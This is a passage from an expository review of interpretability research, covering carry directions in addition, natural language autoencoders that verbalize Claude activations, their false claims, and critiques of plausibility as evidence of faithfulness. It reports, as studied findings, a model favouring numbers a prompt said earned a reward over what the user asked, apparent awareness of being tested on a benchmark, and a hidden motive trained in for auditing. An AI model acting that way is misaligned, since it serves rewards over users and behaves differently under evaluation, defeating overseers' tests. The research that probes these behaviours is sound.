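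Yet the model's addition seems to depend little on this subspace. Removing it lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Prompts with and without a carry also differed along one direction in the subspace, while the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. For subject-verb agreement, the two directions could align. The carry signal could also be used to change sums by amounts other than 10.

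The evidence isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, and the model may represent carrying in a more complicated way elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues also don't define exactly when two directions are unrelated. Both the explanation of addition and the one about gender and verb number passed the intervention test. Knowledge of English is enough to reject the one about gender and verb number, but knowing that people add by carrying makes the explanation of addition more believable.

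### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that translates an activation directly into English. They work mainly at Anthropic and applied the method to three Claude models. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
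2. The *activation reconstructor* reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

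Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. This step alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style.

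#### Evidence that the text is informative

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions generally became more informative during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The verbalizer's descriptions also don't seem to contain information in a private code, because paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

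The descriptions can also help people change a model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with a suitable new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description did not work in Opus 4.6, though it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

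In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditing agent had to uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

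#### False claims in fluent text

The verbalizer also generates false claims about the text. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Another correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

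If the score favoured true claims, deleting a true claim should harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. On average it did, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. These tests covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it. In practice, Anthropic looks for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before relying on them, but its announcement describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text.

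### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can support one part of a description while leaving another untested. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then lower the score only slightly. Any change in the score would depend on how far the new wording moved the reconstruction, not on whether the claim was true.

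They interpret the deletion results in the same way. A false claim about a related subject helps more than an unrelated one because it points to roughly the right region of activation space. On this view, true claims help most because they are usually closest.

Šekrst and Geld accept the successful edits to the rhyme as evidence, but the evidence comes from the change in the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They also think some conclusions go too far. In one experiment, the prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may have acted like a changed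 instruction.

The disagreement matters most for claims that a model knows it is being tested. According to Anthropic, the descriptions suggested such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the measured awareness, and steering the model towards or away from it had the expected effects. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that represented only an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond the same way.

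This argument doesn't show that claims about what an activation does are usually false. A copy of the model may make good guesses, and the score should penalise guesses that are far off the subject. But the score gives little protection against errors that are close to the truth, such as confusing "this looks like a test" with "Claude believes this is a test".

To check such a claim, Šekrst and Geld propose editing only the part of the description about what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. For example, if the claim is that the model believes it is being tested, one edit could change that supposed belief and another only the description of the prompt's format.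 The claim would gain support if steering with the first edit, but not the second, changed the model's behaviour in a safety test.

As with parasite features, steering can work through a connection that the model doesn't normally use, so researchers should also remove the relevant direction during an ordinary run and see whether the behaviour disappears. They could try the whole procedure on models with deliberately implanted motives, where they know the right answer. Passing these tests would support the particular claim, but judging the method would require testing a random sample of its claims, not just those selected as interesting.

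### Do convincing explanations tend to be faithful?

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness that uses activation patching. It studied explanations that six Gemma 2 models wrote for their own answers. The models came in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), each with and without instruction tuning.

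To measure faithfulness, the study changed words in the input so that the right answer changed. It then restored the model's original activations at one token and layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration brought back the original answer. It did the same for the explanation. An explanation scored well if the same tokens and layers mattered for both the answer and the explanation. GPT-4o judged plausibility by answering six questions about each explanation, with human-written explanations as a reference.

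Yeo and colleagues compared plausibility and faithfulness on two tasks, and on both, models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores. They used 100 questions per task but only six models, and they urge caution because of the small sample. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

In general, the models that followed instructions did better on both measures, so differences in ability between models could explain much of the correlation. The correlation doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful. The faithfulness score also doesn't measure whether an explanation's content is accurate. An explanation could depend on the same activations as the answer and still misdescribe the reasoning.

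Yanda Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and successful prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites recent experiments in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answers were wrong. Persuasive explanations can therefore mislead people about the answer, though an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful.

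All of this evidence concerns explanations that models write about themselves. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation directly for circuits. For neurons, the closest evidence is that people prefer descriptions with higher simulation scores, but those scores don't test what a neuron does. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with random directions are a reason not to assume that the correlation is strong.

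### Readable or persuasive?

If a verbalizer and a reconstructor developed a private language, they might reproduce every activation perfectly, but their explanations would be useless to people because nobody could understand them. Herrewijnen and colleagues say of explanations in general that a faithful one may be too technical for people to act on, and that people can't safely act on an unfaithful one either.

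This is a good reason to require that explanations be readable, but not to reward them for being persuasive. Background knowledge can also help check an explanation, as it does for the rule about gender and verbs. An explanation should be tested again if it seems strange or if it merely agrees with what people expected.

Plausibility would become a worse check if researchers optimised for it. Several circuits can pass the same ablation tests, and a researcher who always chose the one with the best story would be selecting for plausibility rather than accuracy. Training a verbalizer on people's approval would be even riskier, because it could learn to make its false claims more convincing. Even without such training, its fluent style comes partly from summaries in which another model imagined what a language model might be thinking.

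Researchers can make explanations easier to read without rewarding agreement with human expectations. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how they calculated the verbalizer's reward and got clearer, more coherent text at the same level of reconstruction. Researchers who ask people to judge explanations can mix in random examples without labeling them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. If the judges find the random examples just as meaningful, their approval of the real ones is not evidence about the model.
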